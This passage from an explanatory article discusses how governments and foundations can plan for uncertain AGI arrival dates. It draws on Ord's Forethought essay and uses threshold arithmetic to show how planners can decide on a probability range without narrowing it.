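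Which evidence to act on also depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI can do in tests, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat before anyone sells it. Help for workers can wait until jobs and wages measurably change, but governments have to set up the programs years earlier. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts, because stopping and restarting it is expensive.

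In the Forethought essay, Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society put somewhat more effort into preparing for early AGI than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be focusing too much on an early date. If AGI arrives in 2035, different politicians and companies may be in charge and the technology may have changed, so plans built around today's conditions could be useless. Slower work, such as founding a research field or training students, would have had time to produce results. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to work, it remains the best about half the time, even after accounting for the chance that AGI arrives first.

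Unlike Deutsch, Ord uses probabilities to reach this advice. He also warns officials against picking whichever plausible date they prefer. That would be like a mayor hearing that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carrying on as if it won't.

### Deciding which scenarios deserve money

Critics of planning without probabilities can reply that planners still use them, at least implicitly, when deciding how to spend money. Nobody can prepare for every scenario, and a government that spends a billion dollars preparing for early AGI but nothing preparing for an alien invasion evidently thinks early AGI is more likely. Analysts also use probabilities to choose which futures to simulate, since they can't simulate them all.

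A planner often needs to know only whether a probability is above some threshold. Suppose a testing laboratory costs $10 million, would prevent $500 million of harm if AGI arrives by 2035, and would otherwise be useless. It is worth building if the chance of AGI by then is above 2%. People who say 10% and people who say 60% can therefore agree to build it, and someone whose range is 10% to 60% can make the same decision without narrowing it.

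The foundation's choice between short projects and a long research program is harder, because its range includes 31%, the probability at which the better plan changes. If it puts all its money into short projects, it is acting as though the chance is at least 31%, whether or not it states a number. It could split the money, or look for evidence that would move the whole range to one side of 31%.
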